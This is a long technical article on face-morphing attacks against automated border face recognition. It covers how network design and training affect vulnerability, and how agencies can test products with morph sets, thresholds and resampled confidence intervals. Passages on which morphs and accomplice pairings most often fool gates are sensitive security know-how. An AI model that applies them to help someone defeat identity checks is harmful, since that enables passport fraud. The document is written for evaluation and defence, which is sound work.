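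A low MMPMR also applies only to the morphs in the test. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) divides NIST's morphs into three tiers: low-quality images from tools that anyone can use, images from automated research methods, and high-quality images made with commercial software. NIST has since added morphs from newer image generators to its tests of detectors, including two diffusion methods that Ngan mentioned in May 2026. An algorithm's height on the plot doesn't show how it would do on each type. The ranking of the research networks changed with the type of morph, and the ranking of commercial algorithms may too.

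Small differences within a band may also be due to chance. One of NIST's high-quality sets contained only 323 morphs in 2022. An MMPMR of 24% on a set that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so a gap of two or three points would mean little. The 15-point gap between cybercore-002 and visteam-003 would be well outside that margin.

The choice of threshold is harder to allow for. An agency that follows Frontex's limit of 0.1% may run its gates at an FMR ten times as high as the one on the plot, so its comparator will accept more morphs. The agency can't work out the increase from one point. In the 2019 experiment, moving from an FMR of 0.01% to 0.1% multiplied the share of landmark morphs accepted by 2.5 for SENet128, but only by about 1.5 for LtNet256. Two commercial algorithms at the same height on NIST's plot could likewise differ widely at an agency's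 own threshold.

An agency that uses the same threshold as NIST may still get a different FMR. Grother and colleagues report that an algorithm's FMR can vary by a factor of 1,000 between demographic groups, with more false matches among women, older people and people from parts of Asia and Africa. If the comparator places different people in a group closer together, it will probably also place a morph of two of them closer to both contributors. An agency whose travellers differ from the people in NIST's photographs could therefore get a different MMPMR, and attackers could choose contributors from a group that the comparator separates poorly.

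Automated gates also work differently from a test on stored pairs of images. Matteo Ferrara of the University of Bologna pointed out at the 2022 conference that gates match several video frames against the passport, and that each supplier chooses among the frames in its own way, as Biometric Update reports. If a gate accepts the best of several frames, a morph gets several chances to pass. Ngan and colleagues similarly caution that their detector results should not be taken as a measure of how the systems would perform in applications.

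## What makes one network more vulnerable than another

NIST can measure how much commercial algorithms differ, but it cannot inspect them to find out why. Researchers who train their own networks can change one part and see whether the share of accepted morphs changes. The likely causes are the network's training photographs, loss function, embedding length and architecture, and how insensitive it is to the ghosting and smoothing that blending leaves behind. Only some of these have been tested under even roughly controlled conditions.

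### Architecture, embedding length and training photographs

A network's depth seems to have little effect on its vulnerability, and the effect has no consistent direction. When Ibsen and colleagues compared 50-layer and 100-layer networks at an FMR of 0.1%, doubling the number of layers changed RIAPAR, the sum of the attack success rate and the FNMR, by at most four percentage points. At 0.001%, the deeper AdaFace scored seven points worse than the shallower one, but the deeper MagFace scored four points better. The effect of larger differences in design is harder to judge, because the Light CNN and the SENets in the 2019 experiment were also trained on different photographs.

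The best evidence on embedding length comes from two closely related networks, SENet128 and SENet256. At an FMR of 0.1%, SENet256 accepted 6.8 percentage points more of the landmark morphs than SENet128. One possible reason is that the angles between different people's embeddings cluster more tightly around 90° in more dimensions, which allows a looser threshold. But this is only one pair of networks, each trained only once.

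The idea that training photographs affect vulnerability is speculative. LtNet256, which accepted the most landmark morphs in 2019, was the only one of the three networks not trained on VGGFace2, which has hundreds of pictures of each person. Many varied pictures of one person may teach a network to place them closer together. Wrong labels could also matter. If a collection files two people under one name, training pushes the network to embed both faces near the same point, which makes it easier for a morph of the two to match both. A researcher could test the effect of wrong labels by training one design twice, once on clean labels and once on corrupted ones.

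### What a margin loss does

Most current face networks learn with a margin loss. During training, the network holds one direction on the sphere for each person in the training data, and the loss depends on the angle $\theta_y$ between a photograph's embedding and the correct person's direction. For a single photograph, the ArcFace version is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}},$$

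where the $\theta_j$ are the angles to everyone else's directions, $s$ is a constant that sharpens the differences, and $m$ is the margin. Without the margin, the network names the right person as soon as $\theta_y$ is smaller than every $\theta_j$. A common margin of 0.5 radians, about 29°, makes it behave as if the photograph were 29° further from the correct direction than it is.

Suppose two people's directions are 90° apart and a photograph of one of them has an embedding on the arc between them. Without a margin, the embedding is on the correct side of the decision boundary if it is within 45° of that person's direction. With the margin, it has to be within about 31°. The loss therefore draws the embeddings of each person's photographs together and keeps those of different people apart.

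Andrews and colleagues expected that better separation might allow lower threshold angles, which would stop more morphs. But they also recognized that the harder a loss pushes different people's embeddings apart, the more reliably the embeddings of two random people end up at right angles, which leaves the ideal morph 45° from each. A comparator remains vulnerable to such morphs as long as its threshold is above the angles they reach.

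An operator who holds the false match rate (FMR) fixed will loosen the threshold for a network that places strangers closer to 90° apart. *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* shows this effect in two algorithms. The newer one, based on ArcFace, separated midpoint morphs from genuine pairs better than the older one did. But it improved even more at separating strangers from genuine pairs, so the threshold moved to a lower similarity score and let more of the morphs through.

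When a network clusters each person's photographs more tightly, an operator has more room to lower the threshold. If two people are 90° apart and each live photograph is 60° from that person's portrait, an ideal morph is only 9° further from the live photograph than the portrait is. This gap grows to 17° when the live photograph is 40° from the portrait, and to 28° when it is 20° away. A threshold below 45° would stop every ideal morph of such people, but the networks of 2019 would have rejected most honest travellers at that threshold.

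Researchers only partly know how much the choice of loss matters in practice. Ibsen and colleagues measured RIAPARs for ArcFace, MagFace and AdaFace that differed by at most seven points at equal depth and FMR. But all three are margin losses, and MagFace and AdaFace mainly add adjustments for image quality. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how vulnerability would change if a developer replaced a margin loss with a plain one, or with a loss designed around morphs.

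### Separating genuine pairs from ideal morphs

One way to tighten the clusters is to keep training the network to pull photographs of the same person together long after it can tell that person from everyone else. Andrews and colleagues considered this but objected that it is known to cause overfitting. The network gets better at grouping photographs of the people it trains on, but the improvement does not carry over to people outside the training data, who are the only people a border gate checks.

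Ordinary training separates mated pairs (two images of the same person) from non-mated pairs (images of two different people). One proposal is to separate mated pairs from ideal morphs instead, using a loss that compares whole distributions of distances. The developer would not need to make any morphs, because an ideal morph is represented by the midpoint between two people's embeddings, which is simple to calculate. Training could also stop pulling embeddings of the same person together once the two distributions no longer overlapped, an advantage over training that keeps pulling them closer indefinitely.

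The proposal reduces the risk of overfitting but doesn't remove it. Ideal morphs are much closer to a person than strangers are, so the network still has to place each person's photographs closer together than ordinary training requires. Andrews and colleagues did not test whether it would also do so for new faces.

### Training with morphs

Other researchers put actual morphs into the training data. Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2020), in *Improving deep-learning-based face recognition to increase robustness against morphing attacks*, treated morphs just like real images during training and tested the network on a type of morph it had not seen. This made recognition more robust, but they concluded that significant improvements would take more work. According to Ibsen and colleagues, the first experiment of this kind, apparently the same one, retrained only the last layer of an already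 trained network, using a triplet loss. Training with this loss adjusts the embeddings until an anchor photograph is closer, by a set margin, to another picture of the same person than to a picture of someone else.

Ibsen and colleagues themselves left the finished networks untouched and trained a small four-layer network to convert each embedding into a new one. Their loss, TetraLoss, adds a morph to the usual three images:

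$$L = \max\{\,d(a,p)+m-\min[d(a,n),\,d(a,x)],\;0\,\}.$$

Here $a$ is the anchor, $p$ another photograph of the same person, $n$ a stranger, $x$ a morph made partly from the person's face, and $d$ the distance between embeddings. Training pushes the stranger or the morph away from the anchor, whichever is closer. The network was trained on FERET with morphs from two landmark programs and tested on FRGC with morphs from two others.

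They also tried an ordinary triplet loss in which the morph replaced the stranger. The table gives results for the 100-layer ArcFace as percentages. The original network's FNMR was close to zero throughout, so its RIAPAR roughly equals its attack success rate.

| FMR | Original: attacks accepted | Triplet with morphs: attacks accepted | FNMR | TetraLoss: attacks accepted | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
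| 0.1 | 76 | 8 | 17 | 27 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 58 | 3 | 36 | 14 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 28 | 1 | 56 | 6 | 10 |

The triplet version stopped nearly all the attacks but, like visteam-001 in NIST's test, rejected too many honest travellers to be practical. Ibsen and colleagues had expected this, since training a network only against morphs neglects the task of telling complete strangers apart. TetraLoss cut successful attacks by almost two-thirds while keeping the FNMR at about 1% at the Frontex setting.

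That gain looks smaller when compared with the original network at a stricter threshold. At an FMR of 0.001%, the unaltered ArcFace accepted 28% of attacks, with an FNMR still close to zero. On these photographs, an operator could therefore have had about the same protection as TetraLoss gives at 0.1% by tightening the original network's threshold. TetraLoss is more useful at a stricter threshold, where it reduced accepted attacks to 6% but rejected one genuine pair in ten. The results do not show how many genuine pairs the original network would have rejected at a threshold strict enough to match that 6%. With the 50-layer ArcFace, TetraLoss did worse than the original at 0.001%, with a RIAPAR of 32% against 25%, because the FNMR rose to 29%.

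Overfitting may explain part of that rise. Distances between embeddings of length one cannot exceed 2, but Ibsen and colleagues set the margin to 3, so the loss never reaches zero. Training keeps pulling photographs of the same person closer together for as long as it runs, similar to the endless contraction that Andrews and colleagues warned against. The training set also had only 529 people, and Ibsen and colleagues expect a larger one to help.

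The experiment also helps explain where vulnerability comes from. The small network receives only 512 numbers from ArcFace, not the image itself, yet it moves many morphs away from their contributors. Those numbers must already have contained information that distinguished morphs from ordinary portraits, and ArcFace's own distance measure made little use of it.

### Traces of blending

A network trained on morphs may learn to detect the mixture of two identities, or just the marks of the morphing software. Self-morphs, which blend two photographs of the same person, help to separate these possibilities because they have the ghosting and smoothing of a morph but only one identity. A network trained with self-morphs as genuine images can no longer treat every sign of blending as a reason to place a face far from the person's other photographs.

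In *Quadruplet Loss For Improving the Robustness to Face Morphing Attacks*, Medvedev and Gonçalves (2024) trained a 50-layer network with and without self-morphs. They compared an ordinary triplet loss with a quadruplet loss that adds a morph and pushes it away from its contributors. The test used 2,142 pairs of people, with enrolment portraits from a professional camera and live photographs from a smartphone. For each morph, the researchers calculated the share of each contributor's live photographs that it matched, multiplied the two shares, and then averaged the products over all morphs. The table gives these averages as percentages, at thresholds that reject 1% of mated pairs.

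| Training | Landmark morphs accepted | StyleGAN morphs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet | 97.9 | 96.8 |
| Triplet with self-morphs | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| Quadruplet | 93.5 | 64.2 |
| Quadruplet with self-morphs | 97.9 | 96.7 |

The quadruplet loss cut the success rate of StyleGAN morphs by about a third, to 64.2%, but adding self-morphs to the training data raised it to 96.7%, almost eliminating the benefit. Medvedev and Gonçalves write that self-morphs had no significant impact, which is true of the triplet network but hard to reconcile with this result. The quadruplet network trained without self-morphs had most likely learned to recognise traces left by the generator. These traces would have been useful in both training and testing, since both used landmark and StyleGAN morphs.

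Sensitivity to the marks of blending can therefore change vulnerability a great deal, even when the architecture and loss stay the same. This makes ghosting a more credible explanation for the 2019 gap, but ordinary networks, which are not trained to detect these marks, may not differ as much in their sensitivity to them. A researcher could test this by measuring how much further apart each network places a self-morph and a live photograph of the same person than two unaltered photographs of that person. The same doubt applies to TetraLoss, because Ibsen and colleagues do not report training it with self-morphs and tested it only on landmark morphs.

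This kind of resistance would fade as morphing software left fewer traces. Kelly warns in *Morphing Attack Detection* that researchers' heavy use of landmark morphs can lead them to underestimate how vulnerable face recognition is.

In *MorphGuard*, Medvedev and Gonçalves again used margin losses, this time with self-morphs in all the morph-based training. They gave the network two classifiers and labelled each morph as one contributor in the first and as the other in the second. They then trained seven versions on the same images, changing only the extra margin for morphs. At an FNMR of 1%, all six versions with an extra margin, positive or negative, accepted fewer morphs of every type than the version without one. The largest drop was from 82.4% to 75.8%.

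The version without an extra margin was also by far the least accurate on the benchmark, with an FNMR of 31.5% at an FMR of 0.1%, compared with 12.0% to 18.7% for the others. A less accurate network needs a looser threshold to keep its FNMR at 1%, so it accepts more morphs. The extra margin may therefore have reduced vulnerability mainly by improving ordinary recognition.

A second experiment tests more directly what morphs add to training. The researchers took a network trained only on genuine photographs and continued its training with morphs included. It then accepted three types of morph less often and the other three more often, but every change was less than two points. The researchers report better ordinary verification on their benchmark, but in their figures the FNMR rose from 27.7% to 30.5% at an FMR of 0.1%.

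The labels may limit what this method can achieve. If the network used half of each embedding for one classifier and half for the other, a morph would match each contributor on one half and be at right angles on the other, giving a cosine of 0.5, or an angle of 60°. That is further from each contributor than an ideal morph would be, but it would still pass at a threshold of 67°.

### Look-alikes and twins

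These experiments did not use twins, although Ngan has suggested that using them could make networks more resistant to morphs. Developers who use triplet training often look for "hard negatives", pictures of different people that the network scores as similar. They could add known look-alikes and twins to these.

The likely benefit has a limit. If such training moved a pair of look-alikes from 70° apart to 90°, their ideal morph would move from 35° to 45° from each portrait. An attacker would gain less from choosing a similar accomplice, but the morph would still match both portraits as well as one made from two random people. Reducing vulnerability further would require the network to distinguish a person from a morph by small differences, and training on twins might not teach that.

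### Networks that differ only by chance

Vulnerability may also vary for reasons that no developer chose. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that perform equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. The random seed, a number that determines such things as the initial weights and the order of the training images, can affect which of these models the procedure produces.

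"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" compares models in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. In each area, models that performed equally well on held-out data differed on stress tests, which use specially chosen inputs to probe one kind of behaviour. The results differed even when only the random seed used in training had changed.

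Face recognition meets the conditions for the same problem. The usual training and tests don't determine where a network should place a blend of two faces, so nothing in the procedure favours a network that resists morphing among the many that would have the same FMR and FNMR. A morph test is a stress test because it checks this undetermined behaviour.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict built into the task. If accurate recognition forced a network to accept morphs, every well-trained copy would have much the same weakness. If the task were underspecified, the copies would differ, and a developer might find or train a resistant one without giving up accuracy. The "morphing attack paradox" described by Ibsen and colleagues is a claim that the task contains such a conflict. The large differences in vulnerability between networks of similar accuracy fit underspecification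 better, but those networks also differ in design and data, so this evidence is not conclusive.

Some evidence suggests that chance effects are modest. The six unaltered networks in Ibsen and colleagues' study differ in loss, depth and presumably random starting weights, yet their RIAPARs at an FMR of 0.1% have a standard deviation of only about two points. Unless these influences happened to cancel out, the seed cannot have mattered much there. If the same spread applied to the networks of 2019, chance could just about account for the 6.8 points between the two SENets, but not for the 29 points between SENet128 and LtNet256.

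A direct test that would settle the matter does not appear to have been published. A laboratory would train perhaps ten copies of one network on the same photographs with the same loss, changing only the random seed. It would set each copy's threshold on the same large set of non-mated pairs, taken from the collection that supplies the morphs, and measure the FNMR to confirm that the copies are equally accurate. It would then test all ten on the same landmark morphs and on embedding-based morphs tuned to an eleventh network, and compare the MMPMRs.

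Training ten copies of a network would give the standard deviation of their vulnerability to within about a quarter of its value. If the standard deviation were two points, a ten-point difference between two designs would be well beyond chance. If it were seven, chance alone could explain most of the differences between similarly accurate research networks, and a buyer would have to test the exact copy on offer. Including self-morphs in the same test would show whether the more vulnerable copies were simply those insensitive to ghosting. A laboratory that can't train ten full networks could start with the small converter that Ibsen and colleagues placed on top of ArcFace, which takes far less computation to train repeatedly.

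## How to test vulnerability before deployment

Retraining the network, changing the camera or using a different kind of morph can change how many morphs a comparator accepts, so an agency can't infer a product's vulnerability from published results on similar products. It has to test the software it plans to install, using photographs and rules like those used at its own gates.

### Set the threshold first

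The tester should set the threshold first, because every later result depends on it. The tester should use the same non-mated pairs to set the threshold for every product, and the photographs should include passport-style portraits and live pictures from a gate camera.

Such photographs are hard to obtain because privacy law limits what an agency may do with travellers' faces. Computer-generated faces would avoid that problem, but EdgeFace's threshold for an FMR of 0.1% differed considerably between the two generated collections, FLUXSyn-ID and Syn-Multi-PIE, that Apila used in July 2026. The study also tested 2,175 landmark morphs of 102 people at each of these thresholds and at a third threshold, which was set on both collections combined. The last two columns are percentages.

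| Faces used to set the threshold | Cosine threshold | Mated pairs rejected on Color FERET | Morphs accepted as both people |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUXSyn-ID | 0.492 | 0.000 | 73.4 |
| Both collections | 0.567 | 0.000 | 41.6 |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | 0.640 | 0.329 | 13.6 |

The comparator's error rates on the real portraits of Color FERET are very low at all three settings, but it accepts 73.4% of the morphs at one setting and 13.6% at another. If a tester set one product's threshold on FLUXSyn-ID and another's on Syn-Multi-PIE, the products' morph acceptance rates could differ by about 60 percentage points even if the products were identical.

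Always choosing the strictest threshold would not solve this. On varied web photographs, the Syn-Multi-PIE threshold rejected 28.5% of mated pairs and the combined threshold rejected 14.2%. Apila recommends generated faces only for a first estimate. An agency should then check the threshold on real photographs from the intended setting, add a safety margin and test with morphs. (One of the study's other figures cannot be right. It gives 2.5% of morphs accepted at a threshold of 0.630, although the stricter 0.640 accepts 13.6% of the same morphs.)

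The tester should save every score, not just the answer "same" or "different". The tester can then calculate the MMPMR at several FMRs and at equal FNMRs without running the software again. This matters because a product can be the most vulnerable at an equal FMR and the least vulnerable at an equal FNMR, as ArcFace was in one earlier comparison.

### Choose the people to blend

Random pairs give a useful baseline, but an attacker would look for a suitable accomplice. Scherhag and colleagues warned in 2017 that a test with many dissimilar pairs makes the attack look weaker than it is. They advised testers to sort people by features such as skin, hair, gender and age before pairing them.

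Kessler and colleagues measured how much the choice of pairs matters. They paired people of the same gender and ethnicity who were at most five years apart in age, either at random or by finding the most similar embeddings. They tested the morphs on four research networks and two commercial products, using four live photographs of each person. With one landmark program, 47% of the morphs from random pairs matched both people at least once on four or more of the six systems, compared with about 70% to 90% of those from similar pairs.

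A network also accepted more morphs when the pairs were chosen using its own embeddings. This is expected, because the people in those pairs have embeddings that are close together on that network's sphere. A tester who uses one candidate product to choose the pairs therefore gives that product a harder test than its competitors get.

In *StableMorph*, Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) chose face pairs with ArcFace, which was also one of the four networks they tested. This mattered little for their main aim of comparing morphing methods, but it would make a comparison of the four networks unfair. Testers can avoid this by choosing pairs with a face recognition system they are not considering buying.

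The choice of which people to morph together can also change which product looks more vulnerable. Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Face Morphing Attacks*, made landmark morphs of 16 pairs of unrelated look-alikes and 16 pairs of identical twins. They also morphed pairs of other people from the same two collections who were neither look-alikes nor twins. The table gives the percentage of even blends that succeeded against ArcFace and a commercial product from Cognitec, at an FMR of 0.1%.

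| People blended | ArcFace | Commercial product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, look-alike collection | 80.2 | 60.5 |
| Look-alikes | 96.9 | 100 |
| Ordinary pairs, twin collection | 60.4 | 91.8 |
| Identical twins | 70.6 | 100 |

A tester who used only ordinary pairs from the look-alike collection would have concluded that ArcFace was more vulnerable. The other three rows suggest the opposite. The ranking differs between the two sets of ordinary pairs, so the photographs themselves seem to affect it. With only 16 pairs of look-alikes and 16 of twins, the exact percentages are very uncertain.

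When testing morphs of twins, the tester should first compare the twins' ordinary photographs with each other and separately report any pairs that already match. The commercial product's scores for pairs of twins overlapped heavily with its scores for two pictures of the same person, so some twins could probably have used each other's unaltered passports. A successful morph of such a pair is not evidence of vulnerability to morphing.

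How much each person contributes to the morph also matters, since attackers may favour the accomplice. In the ordinary pairs from the look-alike collection, the commercial product accepted 60.5% of even blends but only 2.3% of unequal blends made with a morphing factor of 0.3. ArcFace's rate fell only from 80.2% to 71.1%. The gap between the two systems therefore grew from 20 points to 69, which a test with only even blends would have missed.

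### Choose the morphs

At least one set should consist of landmark morphs, which favour no candidate product. It is better to make these with two landmark programs, because some networks' results have varied greatly between programs. The tester could also retouch a copy of each morph to remove ghosting. If a product rejects the original but accepts the retouched copy, the ghosting probably caused the rejection.

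The test should also include morphs from newer image generators. The diffusion method in *Arc2Morph* generates a portrait from a blend of two people's identity information, extracted with ArcFace. On one collection of real faces, 98.7% of its morphs matched both people on all three commercial products in the study, compared with 70.2% to 95.9% for seven landmark programs. On a collection of computer-generated faces, however, the two best landmark programs had higher rates, 73.5% and 74.0%, than the diffusion method, at 63.6%.

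The live pictures should come from a camera, not from the image generator that made the morphs. *Arc2Morph* also reports a test with ten live pictures of each person made with the same generator as the morphs. Its morphs fooled all three products in 99.9% of cases when one picture of each person had to match, and in 84.3% when all ten had to. *Arc2Morph* attributes part of this success to the shared generator.

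Embedding-based morphs can make a test unfair. The ranking of the 2019 networks reversed when the morphs were tuned to one of them. If suppliers give access to their products' embeddings, the tester can make a separate set of morphs for each product and run every set on all the products. If only one supplier gives access, morphs tuned to its product would put that product at a disadvantage, so the tester should tune them to several outside networks. Worst-case morphs are easy to add, but they hardly separate products whose bounds are all near 100%.

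Each type of morph also needs its own result, because an average across types depends on the mixture the tester chooses. Suppose one product accepts 90% of landmark morphs and 30% of embedding-based morphs, and another accepts 50% and 80%. With equal numbers of each type, the averages are 60% and 65%, so the first product appears less vulnerable. If three-quarters of the morphs are landmark morphs, the averages are 75% and 57.5%, and the second appears less vulnerable.

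An agency that accepts paper photographs should print and scan the morphs with equipment like its own. *Morphing Attack Potential* (Ferrara, Maltoni and colleagues, 2022) found little overall difference between digital and scanned morphs. A morph counted as successful if each contributor matched it at least once on any of four networks, and 40.5% of digital morphs and 39.1% of scanned morphs succeeded. But pooled figures can hide changes in individual networks, and in other research printing and scanning reversed the networks' ranking by vulnerability. The tester therefore needs separate results on scans for each product.

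### Decide what counts as success

The test needs several live pictures of each person and a rule for combining the results, because a gate may use several video frames and allow retries.

Scherhag and colleagues proposed two such rules. Under MinMax-MMPMR, a morph succeeds if each contributor matches it at least once. ProdAvg-MMPMR, which Medvedev and Gonçalves used, is the average product of the two contributors' shares of matching pictures. A third measure, FMMPMR, counts a morph as successful only if every picture of both people matches.

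Kessler and colleagues give an example with three live pictures of each contributor. The morph matches two pictures of one contributor and all three of the other. It counts as 1 under the first rule, 0 under the third, and $\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{3}{3}=\tfrac{2}{3}$ under ProdAvg.

The first rule becomes easier to satisfy with every extra picture. If each picture has an independent chance $p$ of matching, the probability that both people succeed within $k$ attempts is

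$$\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]^2.$$

The table gives the results for $p = 0.6$ as percentages.

| Attempts by each person | At least one match each | Product of shares | Every attempt matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 71 | 36 | 13 |
| 3 | 88 | 36 | 5 |
| 5 | 98 | 36 | 0.6 |

The same morphs and comparator can thus give an MMPMR of 36% or 98%. Scherhag and colleagues warn that the first rule exaggerates success when there are many pictures, and they prefer the product of shares in that case.

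Real attempts are not independent, because frames taken within a second of each other are almost identical. If one fails, the next probably will too. Kessler and colleagues point out that their live pictures were taken at long intervals and so varied more than a gate's frames would. A tester can take short bursts of frames on several days. Each burst can represent a single visit to the gate, and comparing bursts from different days shows how the result changes from one journey to the next.

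The number of attempts can change which product is less vulnerable. A comparator that always accepts half of the morphs and never accepts the others would have an MMPMR of 50% however often people try. The comparator in the table is less vulnerable than this one if each person gets one attempt (36%), but more vulnerable if they get two (71%). The tester should therefore apply the retry rules of the agency's own gates when counting successes.

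### Morphing Attack Potential

ISO/IEC's *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025), published in August 2025, is the international standard for this kind of test. It covers images of faces, irises and fingers. Its main measure is Morphing Attack Potential (MAP), which Ferrara and colleagues had introduced three years earlier. MAP is a table with a row for each number of attempts and a column for each number of systems. The entry in row $r$ and column $c$ is

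$$\mathrm{MAP}[r,c]=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[\min_{n} F_m^{\,n}(r)\ \ge\ c\Big],$$

where $M$ is the number of morphs and $F_m^{\,n}(r)$ is the number of systems on which at least $r$ live pictures of contributor $n$ match morph $m$. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds for both contributors and 0 otherwise.

An invented test has four morphs, two live pictures of each person and two systems, X and Y. The table shows how many of each person's pictures matched.

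| Morph | X, first person | X, second person | Y, first person | Y, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The top row of the MAP table is based on the number of systems on which each person matched at least once. Each person matched on two systems for morphs 1 and 2, and on one system for morphs 3 and 4, so all four morphs count in the first column and morphs 1 and 2 also count in the second.

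The bottom row requires both pictures to match. Morph 1 still passes on two systems for both people, and morph 3 on one. Morph 2 fails because its second person never matched twice on the same system, and morph 4 fails because neither person did.

| Matches required from each person | At least one system | Both systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |

Morph 3 counts in the first column even though neither system accepts it as both people. Its first person passes only on X and its second only on Y, but MAP counts the systems separately for each person. This makes sense if the two people can travel through gates from different suppliers, but it does not measure the vulnerability of either system.

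Each row also gives the number of attempts that must succeed, which is easy to mistake for the number allowed. Ferrara and colleagues used ten live pictures of each person and four research networks. In the column for at least one network, 39.6% of the morphs succeeded when one picture had to match, 23.4% when five had to and 7.6% when all ten had to. The 39.6% is for at least one match in ten attempts, so it isn't comparable with the top row of a test that allowed only one attempt.

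MAP tables describe the strength of a set of morphs, and a buyer cannot use one that covers several systems to choose between them. In the invented test, X accepted three of the four morphs as both people at least once, an MMPMR of 75%. Y accepted two, or 50%. The MAP table doesn't show this difference, and every entry would stay the same if X and Y swapped results. Ferrara and colleagues make the same point, noting that no column belongs to a particular system.

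The choice of systems also affects how strong the morphs appear. Kessler and colleagues summarised their tables with an average that gave more weight to morphs that succeeded repeatedly and against many systems. For the same morphs of random pairs, this average was 0.173 with all six systems and 0.347 without the two networks that had high FNMRs. Ferrara and colleagues had a similar problem, because three of their four networks rejected more than a quarter of genuine pairs. They recommend using systems that work in different ways but are equally accurate.

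To compare products, a tester can calculate a one-column MAP table for each, using the same morphs and live pictures. Each table shows how often the product accepts both people in a morph as the number of required matches rises. According to the standard, such an evaluation "is not a security evaluation". For example, it leaves out the official who issues the passport.

### A choice between two products

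Suppose an agency is choosing between two products, P and Q. It recruits 993 volunteers, the same number of people as in the 2019 morphing test, and takes a portrait and a live picture of each. It sets each product's threshold to give an FMR of 0.1% on the same non-mated pairs. Each product then wrongly rejects 10 of the 993 mated pairs, an FNMR of 1%. Ten rejections are consistent with a true FNMR from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the products' true rates may differ even though their measured rates are the same.

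The agency makes 10,000 landmark morphs from randomly chosen pairs of volunteers and runs all of them on both products.

| | Q accepts | Q rejects |
|---|---|---|
| P accepts | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| P rejects | 1,000 | 5,600 |

The MMPMR is 34% for P and 30% for Q. We can estimate the uncertainty in this four-point difference by scoring each morph +1 if only P accepts it, −1 if only Q does and 0 if they agree. The scores have a mean of 0.04 and a variance $\sigma^2$ of $0.24-0.04^2$, or about 0.238. If the 10,000 morphs were independent, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.238/10{,}000}$, about half a percentage point, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 3.0 to 5.0 points.

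But the morphs are not independent, because each volunteer contributed to about 20 of them. If P handles one person's face unusually badly, that can affect about 20 results. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) studied the same problem in ordinary face comparisons. Its simulation compared two algorithms with equal FMRs, using 50 people with five pictures each. Confidence intervals that ignored the reuse of the same people were too narrow and could lead a tester to wrongly conclude that one algorithm was worse.

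A rough formula shows how much this matters. With $n$ morphs from $N$ people, each morph shares a person with about $4n/N$ others. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of two morphs that share a person, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{4\rho}{N}\right)}.$$

A correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the standard error, to 1.1 points, and the interval then runs from 1.9 to 6.1.

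Making more morphs reduces only the first term. Even if the agency blended all roughly 490,000 possible pairs, the margin of error would still be 1.9 points either way. The agency would do better to recruit more volunteers. Kabbani and colleagues made 1,222 morphs from 102 people in one collection, so each person appeared in about 24. With the same variance and correlation as in this example, a comparison of two networks on that collection would have a margin of error of more than six points. Many published differences between research networks on the same 102 people are smaller than that.

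The agency doesn't know the correlation in advance, but it can account for it by resampling people. A computer draws 993 volunteers at random with replacement, so some come up several times and others not at all. It weights each morph by the number of times one contributor came up multiplied by the number of times the other did, then recalculates the difference between P and Q. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The computer should also recalculate both thresholds each time, using non-mated pairs weighted in the same way, because the thresholds are uncertain too.

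With fixed thresholds, this method would give an interval of about 1.5 to 6.5 points in the example. This interval is slightly wider than the formula's because resampling overstates the uncertainty when a test uses only a few of the possible pairs. A simpler method keeps every comparison that involves a drawn person, but Fogliato and colleagues found that it makes intervals for the FMR too narrow.

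The interval does not include zero, so Q probably does accept fewer morphs of this type. If the difference had been two points, treating the morphs as independent would have given an interval of 1.0 to 3.0, and the products would have seemed to differ. Resampling people would have given about −0.5 to 4.5, and the agency could not have ruled out that the products accept these morphs equally often.

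### Results near 0% or 100%

If every product accepts nearly all the morphs, the test can't show which products are more vulnerable. The tester can make the attacks harder by setting a stricter false match rate (FMR), pairing people who look less alike, or taking the live pictures under poorer conditions. If every product rejects nearly all the morphs, the tester can make the attacks easier by using more similar pairs and better morphs. The report should still include the original results, because a change that reveals differences between products may also make the test less realistic.

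Resampling also fails at these extremes. If a product accepts none of the morphs, every resample also contains no accepted morphs, so the interval has zero width. Fogliato and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works for proportions near 0 or 1, with an adjustment for repeated use of the same people. If a product accepted none of 500 morphs made from 1,000 different people, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 0% to about 0.8%. If the morphs came from fewer people, each used in several morphs, the upper limit would be higher.

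### Differences between groups of people

An overall MMPMR can hide a comparator's greater vulnerability to morphs of one group, even if the comparator is equally accurate on unaltered photographs of every group. *The Influence of the Other-Race Effect on Susceptibility to Face Morphing Attacks* (Mallick, Parde and colleagues, 2022) tested a 101-layer network on Caucasian and East Asian faces. The area under the curve was 1.0 for both groups on unaltered photographs. When the pairs included morphs, it was 0.859 for Caucasian faces and 0.922 for East Asian faces.

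The same-person pairs in this test contained self-morphs, so the network couldn't do well just by treating every blended image as a different person.

The difference between the groups is very uncertain, though. The test with morphs had eight same-person pairs and eight different-person pairs for each group. Comparing every same-person pair with every different-person pair gives 64 comparisons per group. The two scores correspond to 55 and 59 comparisons in the right order, a difference of only four. The study shows that results can be perfect on ordinary photographs and still differ on morphs, but it is too small to establish which group is more at risk.

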